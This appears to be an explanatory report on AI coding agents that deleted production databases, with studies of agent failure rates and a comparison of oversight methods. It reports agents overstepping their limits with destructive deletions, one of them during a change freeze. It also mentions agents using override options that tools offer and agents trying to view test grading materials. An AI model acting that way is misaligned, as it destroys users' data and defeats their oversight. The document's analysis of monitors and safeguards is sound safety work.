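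The agent supplied the address of the live database, and Prisma cleared all 22 tables and rebuilt the structure from an outdated list of changes that left out two of them. The Russian report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) lists the losses as nearly 130 entries about software tools, along with users, reviews and ratings. Within minutes the agent stopped work and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Backups covered only part of the data, but the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the site. Neither account says how long that took.

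Nobody had to confirm the command, which was `prisma migrate diff`. Even if confirmation had been required, a tired developer could easily have approved it, because "diff" normally means a comparison.

The developer blamed the model and complained that older, "dumb" ones had never wiped the database. Antipov put much of the blame on the unrestricted access. Madden, who works for Prisma, wrote that disasters like this "aren't really agent failures" but failures of the tools. He was promoting a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database, though he was also criticising his company's earlier design.

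### Less certain cases, and the ones nobody reports

The closest parallel to the December outage is also one of the least documented. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's forum, johanstivenrengifo reported asking Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error. The agent deleted the database and its disk, then set up an empty replacement. Abdelwahab says this agent holds destructive changes for the user to review. The post is too short to show whether the customer approved the change without understanding it, or whether the safeguard failed or did not yet exist.

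Later reports mostly concern files, not live services. In October 2026, broadcasters had to postpone a series after an agent deleted it, according to TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the "production server", meaning the server used to make the show. It isn't clear that this was a coding agent. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes damage to a developer's machine, and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* is about one person's documents.

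None of these cases shows how common such deletions are. People rarely write about an agent that cleaned up a test environment correctly, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about failures. Around the time of the PocketOS deletion, Herb Sutter wrote in a blog post, *Poll*, that he regularly heard of agents unexpectedly deleting production data at companies in many industries. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counted 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. That count can't be converted into a failure rate because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed safely over the same period.

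### How the cases compare with December

| | Kiro, December 2025 | Replit, July 2025 | Grigorev, February 2026 | PocketOS, April 2026 | Supabase site, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Resolve an unspecified issue | Build an app, with a freeze on changes | Move a website and remove duplicates | Routine work in staging | Rework a site and repair its database structure |
| Access | An engineer's role, broader than Amazon expected | The app's only database | Grigorev's AWS account | A broad token from an unrelated file | The live database |
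| Likely mistake | Unknown | Unclear; queries had come back empty | Treated the old state file as a list of duplicates | Assumed the deletion would affect only staging | Used the live database as a scratch copy |
| Confirmation | Unknown; no second approval needed | None; Lemkin had forbidden changes | Automatic; Grigorev saw the proposal | None from Railway; unknown for Cursor | None |
| Loss | Cost Explorer in mainland China; data loss unknown | About 2,400 records, later recovered | The whole platform; data later recovered | The production database, later recovered | 22 tables, mostly recovered or rebuilt |
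| Recovery time | 13 hours | Not published | About 24 hours | More than 30 hours | Not published |
| Blame | Amazon blamed user error | Lemkin blamed the agent; Replit accepted fault | Grigorev blamed himself | Crane blamed Cursor and Railway; Railway accepted part | The developer blamed the model; Prisma blamed its older tools |

In the three cases from 2026, the agent ran a destructive command on a live system as though the system were disposable. The command was often normal for the job, and the mistake was in a file, a token or an address. Madden cites another case in which an agent that had to add one field to a database dropped 87 tables because a settings file pointed to production. He adds that when a database tool refuses a dangerous command, its error message often includes the option that overrides the refusal, and an agent trying to finish its task may use it. Anthropic found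 a related problem in its September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, in which its models had discounted evidence that the systems they reached during security tests were real.

Kiro may not have made this mistake. "Delete and recreate the environment" sounds like a plan for the system it was supposed to fix, so it may have deleted the intended environment and misjudged the consequences. In that case, the incident with Railway's built-in agent is a better comparison, though little is known about it.

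The agents all used access that a person had given them or left on the computer, as Kiro apparently did with the engineer's role. PocketOS is the most worrying example because Crane hadn't meant the agent to have that token, so a company can't work out what an agent is able to do just by listing the permissions it meant to grant.

Backups were often within the agent's reach too. Grigorev's snapshots disappeared along with his database, and Crane could no longer see his once the volume was deleted. Both men got their data back because their hosting companies, AWS and Railway, had kept copies that customers couldn't see. Neither man had known he could count on this. Amazon hasn't said whether it needed backups to restore Cost Explorer.

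Written instructions failed in two of the cases. Lemkin had written his warnings in capitals, and Crane had rules in his project's configuration in addition to Cursor's own rules. In Grigorev's case, Claude sensibly advised him to keep the sites separate, but he rejected that advice and later the same evening accepted a bad suggestion from it.

Amazon differs most from the others in its size. Grigorev was working alone late at night, PocketOS is a small business, and the Supabase site was somebody's personal project. In these cases the agent didn't need a colleague's approval, and there was probably no team to check access. Amazon can't say, as a small company could, that it lacked the resources for such checks. It had the staff and a long-established rule that a second person must approve changes, but by the FT's account the engineers didn't need that approval in December.

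Replit's public response is the best comparison for Amazon's, because both companies sell the agent involved. Masad didn't blame Lemkin, even though Lemkin had spent days building on a live database without knowing it. He said the product should not have allowed the deletion, and announced changes to it. Masad was answering a customer's public complaint, while Amazon was talking about its own engineers, who weren't in a position to argue.

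## Do AI-assisted changes fail more often than human ones?

Amazon told the Financial Times, according to The Decoder, that it had not seen evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That is weaker than saying mistakes are no more common, because Amazon could truthfully say it even if it had never compared error rates with and without AI tools. Amazon gave no figures and didn't say what it counted as a mistake, which could be anything from a bug caught in review to an outage.

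To test the claim, Amazon would need to know which changes involved AI tools and which led to incidents. It would also have to compare similar work, because engineers may give AI the easy jobs and keep the risky ones. This comparison is becoming harder because so many of Amazon's engineers now use Kiro that there may soon be few changes made without AI.

Researchers have made similar comparisons using public code. The most careful one found that agents' changes needed fixing more often than people's in 2025. Other measures give mixed results, and none of the comparisons measured outages.

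### Failure rate, volume and damage

Amazon's claim is about the failure rate, the share of changes that go wrong. Customers are affected by the total number of failures, which can rise even if the rate stays the same. If 0.5% of changes fail, a division that goes from 1,000 changes a week to 3,000 will have 15 failures a week instead of 5. To get back to 5, it would have to cut its failure rate to about 0.17%.

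Total harm also depends on how much damage each failure does. If the extra changes are small and each failure does a third as much damage as before, customers are no worse off overall. But a few failures can account for most of the damage, as the outage of 5 March did on Amazon's shopping site. An agent with a very low failure rate could still be too dangerous to use on live systems if it occasionally deletes a production database.

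Companies often track stability with two measures that RedMonk (2025) describes. The change failure rate is the share of deployments that fail, and the rework rate is the share that are unplanned and made to fix problems in production. Both are proportions, so neither would have changed in the example above, even though failures tripled.

The Agile Admin, a blog for people who run software systems, argues that more changes naturally mean more instability, and that this can be worthwhile if the extra features earn more than the failures cost. That is reasonable for a company weighing its own costs and benefits, but less comforting for customers, who bear much of the cost of an outage.

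### What surveys and company data show

DORA, a Google research programme, runs the best-known survey of how companies deliver software. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. It describes AI as an "amplifier" that magnifies the strengths of good organisations and the problems of struggling ones.

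According to TechTarget, AI use in DORA's 2025 survey was still associated with less stable releases but no longer with slower delivery. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, wasn't surprised that speed had improved first, because companies are always under pressure to move faster.

The survey relies on what people say about their own teams, and it can't show that AI caused the instability. Teams under pressure to ship quickly might adopt more AI and also cause more failures. In DORA's sample, 90% of respondents already used AI at work, so the survey provides little evidence about how teams without AI would have done.

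DORA published another report in May 2026, on the financial return from AI. According to a blog post, *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), in DORA's model the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, or from 50 to 60 failures per 1,000 changes. This figure is weaker evidence than a measured rate because it comes from a model for estimating returns.

The same post reports a much more alarming 242% rise in incidents per pull request, which would mean about 3.4 times as many incidents for each change. Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, also gives this figure in its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* and presents it as a finding from its own 2026 data.

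The 242% rise in incidents per pull request is hard to reconcile with other figures published alongside it. According to the blog post, monthly incidents rose by nearly 60%. If both figures described the same companies, the number of pull requests would have fallen by about half, but Faros found that developers were merging 16% more pull requests each. The figures may be averages over different groups of companies. That would explain the mismatch, but it would also mean that they can't be multiplied together and that the 242% doesn't necessarily describe a typical company's experience.

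CircleCI, which sells a service for building and testing code automatically, has more encouraging data. Early in the year, its *The new reality of software delivery* (2026) described most teams as falling behind because their testing and recovery couldn't keep up with the extra code. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), which drew on more than 22 million automated runs, found that by August success rates on teams' main versions of their code had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing broken versions sooner. These figures don't measure outages, because a failed run usually stops a bad change before customers see it. But the recovery suggests that some of the trouble in early 2026 came from teams that hadn't yet adjusted to the tools.

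### Fixes and reverts in open-source projects

Academic researchers mostly study pull requests on GitHub, where anyone can follow what happens to a change after a project accepts it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) has the best like-for-like comparison. It covers 6,774 accepted changes by five coding agents and 5,044 by people, all from popular projects. For each change, the researchers looked for a fix within the next 30 days that edited at least one of the same files. Two of them and a language model then judged whether the later change corrected the earlier one.

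Over the period both groups covered, 3.68% of the agents' changes needed a confirmed fix, compared with 2.34% of the human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes. That estimate is based on only 169 fixed changes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.10 to 2.39, so the agents' true odds could be only slightly higher or more than double.

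The same agent that made the original change also submitted about 70% of the fixes. A fix might address a serious or trivial bug, and some agents may finish their work in two steps. People may also have reviewed the agents' changes less carefully. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite earlier research in which 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, used the same underlying dataset but looked for reverts, in which developers undo a change, within 90 days. The two studies rank the agents quite differently:

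| Author of the change | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues: fixed within 30 days | Kraishan: reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Devin | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Code | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| People | 2.3% | 11.5% |

The fix rates for agents cover a slightly longer period than the rate for people, and the figure for Claude Code comes from only 63 changes. Even so, Codex had the most fixes and the fewest reverts, possibly because its mistakes were usually small enough to patch.

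Kraishan's method may also make Codex look more reliable than it is. The human changes came from 810 projects, but at least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex changes came from other projects. If those projects were less active, developers would have had fewer occasions to revert anything. Kraishan also identified reverts by searching for certain messages in later edits to the file that each change had altered most. In a frequently edited file, that search could find a revert of a different change.

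Differences between projects can reverse a result, as research on infrastructure code shows. This code describes servers and permissions, so it is the closest to what Kiro was working on in December. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compares about 199,000 human pull requests with 38,600 from agents. Projects accepted 87.4% of changes from agents whose involvement was undisclosed, and 78.9% of human changes. But within the same project, and after adjusting for size, tool and month, these agents' changes were 4 percentage points less likely to be accepted than human ones. The gap was 10 points for openly identified agents.

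Acceptance rates are a poor guide to failure rates, because a rejected change can't break anything. The same caution applies to a widely reported finding by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR asked four open-source maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written solutions without telling them who wrote each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark.

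METR had adjusted that figure for the maintainers' strictness, because they approved only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style and others because they didn't work or broke other code. METR stressed that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work. The finding is therefore weak evidence of how often finished AI-assisted changes fail, though it is more relevant to a team that releases whatever passes its tests.

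The most quoted figure of this kind comes from CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review. Its analysis of 470 pull requests found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human code, according to Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a similar ratio, 1.62, but they counted later fixes and CodeRabbit counted problems in the code, so the match is probably a coincidence. CodeRabbit also has an obvious interest in showing that AI-written code needs checking. Nolan cites a claim by another vendor, the security firm Apiiro, that developers using AI introduce ten times as many security issues. Kraishan found the opposite in public projects, where 2.9% of the agents' changes contained a suspicious pattern such as a password written into the code, compared with 4.6% of the human ones.

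David Loker, CodeRabbit's vice-president for AI, explained to Nolan why the evidence is so thin. He said an increase in output is easy to measure, but its effects are much harder to establish.

### How often agents take destructive actions

According to the FT, Kiro ran commands on a live system in December without submitting a change for anyone to approve. So tests of agents operating infrastructure are more relevant to that outage than studies of pull requests.

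*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 server repair and maintenance jobs, such as recovering a database or removing a crashed machine from a cluster. Each combination had three attempts at each job, on real or virtual servers. The models included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. The agents had full administrator rights, and nobody intervened.

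Fable 5 did best, with a perfect result in 78% of its attempts. Across all agents, repairs passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the service worked again, but only 80.9% of the checks on whether the repair would last, for example after a restart. Agents often stopped once the system looked healthy.

A language model reviewed the logs for dangerous actions and flagged 27 of 16,511 commands. Most of these were attempts to look at the test's grading materials. Only three were destructive deletions, one by Grok 4.5 and two by Gemini 3.6 Flash. The agents deleted a database's live data or wiped a machine to force it to rejoin its cluster. These actions closely resemble the decision to "delete and recreate the environment" attributed to Kiro.

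Three deletions in the 515 attempts with logs is a rate of at most about 0.6%. At that rate, a company that let agents carry out 1,000 such repairs a week could expect up to six deletions a week. The real rate could be higher, because the logs were incomplete for several models and the reviewing model may have missed some deletions. Agents can also do damage without an obvious deletion. With 13 of the 18 combinations, an agent inspected a broken database in a way that could destroy the records needed to recover it.

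Those jobs had clear instructions, but *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when instructions are vague. The researchers wrote 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting an old code branch or rolling back a release, and worded each in 32 ways. Some versions named the exact object to change, while others used a phrase like "the old one" when several objects fitted. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in various agents, with requests for confirmation switched off.

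The agents changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 56–68% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent and model. The figure was 27–46% of all runs, including those in which they asked a question or did nothing. When the target was described most vaguely, fewer than one in ten of the runs in which an agent acted were both correct and limited to the task. Even when the target was named exactly, about a third of the runs in which an agent acted went wrong.

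The potential damage also made almost no difference to whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction pointed to a contained system and in 64.0% when it pointed to a shared or production one. Most engineers would hesitate more over production. If Kiro's model had the same weakness in December, being told that customers used Cost Explorer might not have made it less likely to act.

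Many of the mistakes in this test were minor, and Ji and colleagues deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, so the percentages don't predict how often agents cause incidents at work. Neither test included human engineers. A tired person who had to guess what "the old one" meant would sometimes delete the wrong thing too, but nobody has measured how often under the same conditions. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) catalogues 134 destructive operations by coding assistants, but it doesn't give the total number of tasks needed to calculate a failure rate.

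### Do results from older models still apply?

Most of this evidence is about models that companies have since replaced. The pull requests in the two comparisons of fixes and reverts date from December 2024 to July 2025, and the newest model in METR's test was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results are reasonably relevant to the December outage, when Kiro was running on models from 2025, but much less relevant to agents in late 2026.

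Newer models make fewer mistakes on the same work. In InfraBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53% on average, and its successor, Sonnet 5, scored 77% with the same agent program. The gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 was much smaller, from 80% to 83%. Every combination of model and agent program, including the best, sometimes left a job unfinished by failing to clean up after a repair. Two of the three models that Ji and colleagues used were small and cheap. A stronger model might well ask more questions and guess less, but their results can't show that.

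Engineers also give better models harder work. Epoch AI, a research group, used AI models to estimate how long a person would have needed for each of 7,524 changes to the code of OpenAI's Codex. By its estimates, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of an experienced developer's work on a small but growing share of their days. If agents make half as many mistakes on a given task but take on tasks twice as large, a company's failure rate per change may stay about the same.

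The volume of code is also growing. Moritz Plassnig, chief executive of the software company CloudBees, said in December that companies' testing systems couldn't cope with 10 or 100 times more code (Gayton, 2026, *How agentic coding strains enterprise software delivery*). CloudBees sells a way to run fewer tests, so he has a reason to stress the problem, but CircleCI's early-2026 figures are consistent with his claim.

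The 2025 error rates are therefore probably too high for a late-2026 model doing the same task. They are much less useful for estimating how many failures a company should now expect, because the tasks, the agents' access and the number of changes have all grown since then.

### The outages of November 2026

A run of technology failures in November 2026 showed how hard it is to tell whether AI caused an outage. Microsoft's email and office software failed worldwide on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency all had problems the following week. Many people suspected that AI was involved, and The Week ran an article headlined *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026).

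Nobody has published evidence that AI caused any of these failures. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the government and the companies had found no sign that the outages were linked or came from a cyberattack. Microsoft also said that its outage did not stem from "AI / agents". The other companies' brief explanations, such as a software bug at JPMorgan and an internal update at Apple, don't reveal whether an AI tool helped write the code.

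The NSA's case is harder to classify. AI had recently helped to find serious security flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were rushing to fix them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, did not come back up after this patching. The agency mentioned only scheduled maintenance. If Clayton is right, AI was one reason for the work that led to the outage, but that doesn't mean an AI tool made a mistake. Counting the outage as "AI-related" would group it with cases like December's, in which an AI agent reportedly deleted the system itself.

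Microsoft traced its failure partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues tracked problems for only 30 days after each change, so a defect like that would not have shown up in their figures, whether a person or an agent had written it. Kraishan's 90-day window might also have been too short.

Companies may not know which changes involved AI. In the study of infrastructure code, 72% of the agents' pull requests came from undisclosed agents. The researchers identified those, but any they missed would have counted as human work and made the two groups look more alike. Amazon would have the same difficulty with an engineer who asked an assistant for advice and then typed the change herself, as apparently happened before the outage of 2 March. Unless she mentioned the assistant afterwards, Amazon would probably record the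 failure as an ordinary human mistake.

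## Would human review of agents' actions prevent such outages?

Several commentators on the December outage thought a second person should have checked what Kiro was about to do. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that, "AI or not", probably nobody should have that much access to production without peer review. James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, said some of his clients complained of "lazy engineering", in which developers under pressure give the AI too much latitude. He expected them at least to follow normal review and testing procedures.

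Others doubted that people could keep up with the agents. In LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026), Roman Zednik of the testing company Tricentis warned of tools that work "at speeds humans struggle to match". Quinn pointed out that Amazon's new peer review rule depends on the same people Amazon had been laying off. He described the rule as covering AI-generated changes, but Amazon wrote only of "production access".

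By June, Amazon's top security engineer was criticising the "human in the loop" approach, in which a person must approve a machine's decision before it takes effect. *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, 2026) reports that the engineer thinks this approach fails when people have to approve decisions repeatedly, because "humans are not terribly consistent". That view is compatible with Amazon's new peer review rule if the engineer meant the constant small approvals that coding tools require, and not an occasional review by a colleague.

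### What the reviewer would have to approve

AWS's new rule reasonably assumes that a second person would have stopped the deletion. A colleague hasn't spent the past hour struggling with the fault, and the engineer has to explain the plan to her before anything happens. AWS reached a similar conclusion about approval after its 2012 outage. But replacing a broken environment is standard advice, so a colleague who believed this one was disposable might have approved the deletion.

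Whether review would prevent an outage depends largely on what the colleague sees. If she approves only the agent's access, she decides before the agent has a plan. If she reviews finished code, she doesn't see commands the agent runs directly on a live system, as Kiro reportedly did.

Deletions can also be hard to spot in code. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a 2026 analysis of 20,574 sessions, describes a developer who wanted to let people log in without passwords. The developer's agent repeatedly edited the Terraform settings for a Cognito user pool, where AWS stores a site's user accounts. Some of those edits made Terraform replace the whole pool, which the developer said had destroyed existing users' data. A later edit would have deleted the pool again. A reviewer reading only the changed lines might easily have taken them for ordinary login settings.

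If the colleague approves each command, she sees the deletion, but perhaps as one line among dozens or inside a script. In December, she would probably have had the best chance of catching it by reviewing the plan, because "Delete and recreate the environment" is short and mentions the deletion first.

People seem to read an agent's plans more critically than its requests to take a single action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single-action requests. Users may reject many plans for reasons of taste, so the figures don't show that they notice more dangers, but they suggest that users aren't just approving plans without reading them.

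An agent can also depart from an approved plan. Suppose a colleague had approved Kiro's correction of one setting, and the correction failed. The approval would offer little protection if Kiro could then delete something without further approval. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a system in which people approve specific versions of the plan and the tests and decide whether the consequences for production are acceptable, but don't issue every command. The paper doesn't measure how much of people's time this takes.

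### Approval by habit

Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August 2026 it put the figure at 97%, and the Kiro team found almost the same rate among its own users.

Even a perfectly careful reviewer would approve nearly all commands, because most are harmless, so a high approval rate isn't a failure in itself. Users' settings are more worrying. In June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules covered an entire programming language, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

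Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over their own checks. Anthropic tested something close to it with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring.

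The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic used this study to justify replacing most permission requests with its AI reviewer, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so an engineer responsible for a live billing tool would presumably take more care. But even engineers who caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did would miss nearly half of them.

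The testers were in the position of the engineer running Kiro, not the colleague whose approval she would have needed. A colleague who gets one request a week shouldn't tire in the same way, but nobody seems to have measured how often such a colleague catches a bad plan. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) found a similar gap in the evidence on containing agents, which consisted of incident reports and individual organisations' accounts and included no controlled comparison.

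Amazon's retail division required two reviewers during its 90-day reset, but adding a second reviewer may help less than expected. If two reviewers each independently caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, together they would catch about 25%. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because they may share a misunderstanding of the system or each assume that the other has checked.

### Too much to read, and too little knowledge

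Google calls the engineers who keep its services running site reliability engineers, or SREs. *AI in SRE*, a white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on their work with agents, says organisations are aiming for up to four times as much output from AI-assisted developers. It predicts that reviewers who try to read all of that code line by line will tire and start approving it without proper checks. It proposes instead that people review designs and policies before agents write the code, and that one agent write the code while a separate one writes the tests.

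There are signs that people are already failing to review AI-written code. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells a code-checking tool. Although 96% of them didn't trust AI-written code to work correctly, only 48% always checked it before committing it. Josh Epstein of Coder, which sells infrastructure for agents, said that one bank's agents were producing code faster than its security and product reviewers could handle (Anthony, 2026, *Agentic coding needs governance below the model, Coder says*).

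The number of actions to review is a poor explanation for the December outage. As far as anyone knows, one agent was working on one issue, and a colleague could have read its plan in a minute. Volume would be a problem only if the colleague had to approve everything Kiro did. With an agent like Somarouthu's, which mostly reads information, a reviewer who approved only the other actions would get about 31 requests per 1,000 actions.

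The reviewer's limited knowledge is a harder problem to solve. An agent can read thousands of log entries in a few minutes, while the reviewer gets a summary. In the incident that Somarouthu's agent diagnosed in under 14 minutes, the engineer on call needed only one sentence to respond. She would have had to repeat much of the investigation to check the diagnosis properly.

But a reviewer can judge a repair without knowing as much about the fault as the agent does. In December, a basic question about backups or alternatives might have been enough. In *AI in SRE*, a blog post introducing the white paper, Malesevic and Heiser write that Google's agents must be able to explain which options they rejected. Such explanations would make it much easier for a reviewer to ask about alternatives.

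This knowledge may not last. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to keep engineers' manual repair skills alive artificially, and want engineers to design the agents' limits instead. Budichenko, in *AI Agents for Incident Response*, a set of conference slides, warns that junior engineers never learn those skills and senior engineers lose them. If so, companies will increasingly ask people to approve repairs they couldn't carry out themselves. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) says that each of Amazon's remedies, peer review and a corrected wiki, "repairs the environment around the engineer", which does little for the engineer's own understanding.

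### A person approves every production change

*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) follows an engineer called Ramón through a simulated outage. An alarm goes off, and an agent in his terminal compares logs and measurements, then proposes restarting the failing program. Ramón reads the plan and approves it in a few words. The restart fails. The agent finds that similar programs nearby are healthy, which suggests that the fault is in this one, and in under two minutes it finds an error in a recent configuration change. It then writes a correction for Ramón to review before the release.

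Ramón could easily start approving plans out of habit, especially if the agent is usually right. But he reviews a handful of plans per incident rather than hundreds of commands, and other checks come before his. To change production, the agent must choose from a fixed set of tools, each labeled by whether its effects are safe, reversible or destructive. It can't write arbitrary commands. A policy layer can also forbid an action under certain conditions, such as a global restart at peak hours, or require a second person's approval.

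The standard repairs that Carlesso and Medrano Llamas list are diverting traffic, returning to an earlier version, restarting and adding capacity. They don't include deleting an environment. If Kiro had been limited to tools like these, it might have had no way to delete Cost Explorer's environment, even if no one was paying attention. But a fixed set of repairs won't cover every fault, so sometimes an engineer will have to take over or the team will have to add a tool.

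Carlesso and Medrano Llamas write that Ramón's approval is important "at the moment" but will change as Google gains confidence in its agents.

### Review only what is hard to undo

Another option is to let agents make reversible changes freely and require human approval only for the rest. Kathy Kam's distinction between one-way and two-way doors suggests this approach, as do Budichenko's slides. Budichenko writes that keeping a human in the loop "doesn't work" because people rubber-stamp suggestions, but still tells engineers to verify high-risk actions. People may take each request more seriously when they receive few of them, which would make the two positions compatible.

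It isn't always obvious which actions count as dangerous. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had switched off their agents' permission requests to work faster, on machines that also held credentials for production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables from live databases. Both were temporary tables that the developers had just made and planned to rebuild, so nobody lost anything. A rule requiring approval for deletions would have interrupted both developers for no benefit, and enough false alarms would bring back the habit of approving requests automatically. But the same setup would also have let an agent delete a table that mattered. In the Cognito case, a rule about deletions could have missed the agent's edit, which might not have looked like a deletion.

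Waiting for a person can also prolong an outage. *Deploy, Calibrate, Monitor, Heal* (2026) describes an agent that repaired an Elasticsearch search system that had been unreachable for 18 hours. The agent found that another application's old data was filling the disks, and removed about 347 GB of it. It then deleted and recreated 109 indices, the collections in which Elasticsearch keeps its data, because it found no valid copy of them. The system recovered without a person approving any of these steps.

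This is the best example of an agent successfully deleting and recreating things, but it is a weak argument against review. The agent decided by itself that another application's data was no longer needed. A healthy status also doesn't prove that the recreated indices regained their old contents. After 18 hours, a five-minute check by someone who knew both applications would have added very little delay.

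Cost Explorer's customers could also have waited a while for their spending charts, so the engineers probably had time to ask a colleague. If Kiro had been required to stop before destructive actions, and had recognised this as one, the engineers would have had to decide whether to delete the environment.

### Leave it to automated rules

Unlike a human reviewer, a program that applies fixed rules doesn't get tired. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* argues for an independent check at the point where an action takes effect. Epstein, whose company sells controls that run in a layer beneath the model, says controls have to be in that layer. Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that the guardrails built into AI tools are "suggestions rather than hard boundaries".

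Google's white paper describes a check in which agents send each proposed change to a separate control plane. The control plane confirms that the change relates to an open incident, looks for conflicting actions and does a dry run to predict the effects. If the change diverts traffic, the control plane also verifies that enough capacity will remain. The same rules apply to people and agents.

The rules only help if somebody thinks of them in advance. A rule requiring an open incident would probably have allowed the deletion in December, because the engineers had asked Kiro to resolve a real issue. A ban on deleting any environment would have prevented the outage, but it would also block legitimate replacements.

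A rule that blocks dangerous changes, whatever the reason for them, could prevent such an outage. Since the 2017 outage, AWS's S3 tool has blocked requests that would take capacity below a safe minimum. A similar rule for Cost Explorer could have blocked the removal of the last working copy, which would have forced Kiro to build the new environment first. If Cost Explorer was already down, there was no working copy to protect, and the rule might have allowed the deletion. A person would then have had to decide whether anything in the broken environment was worth saving. These safeguards also wouldn't help if the agent could send its commands by a route that bypassed them.

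### Let another AI review the agent

In Anthropic's auto mode, the default for many Claude Code users since August 2026, a second model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. The agent can read files and edit the current project without the second model's approval. For riskier actions, the second model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, then checks anything suspicious more carefully before blocking it. It is given the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar feature in OpenAI's Codex.

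At Anthropic, the reviewer stopped an agent that was trying to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a model graded the sessions and people who approve actions by hand may be doing different work from those who use auto mode.

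The reviewer makes mistakes too. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions, it let 17% through. In most of these, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

In December, a lot would have depended on the engineers' wording. A reviewer like Anthropic's should have blocked the deletion if they had only asked Kiro to resolve an issue, since it doesn't treat a vague request as permission for a destructive action. The reviewer might have allowed the deletion if the engineers had mentioned earlier that Kiro could rebuild things where necessary.

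Anthropic responds to such mistakes by arguing that its reviewer only has to do better than people who click through requests, and by the company's own evidence it does. But Anthropic still recommends that users check the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, a description that fits the December case almost exactly.

### Give agents more freedom as they prove reliable

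Google's reliability engineers plan to combine several of these ideas. Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Monitors the service | Investigate and make all repairs |
| L1 | Also investigates and suggests causes | Decide on the repair and carry it out |
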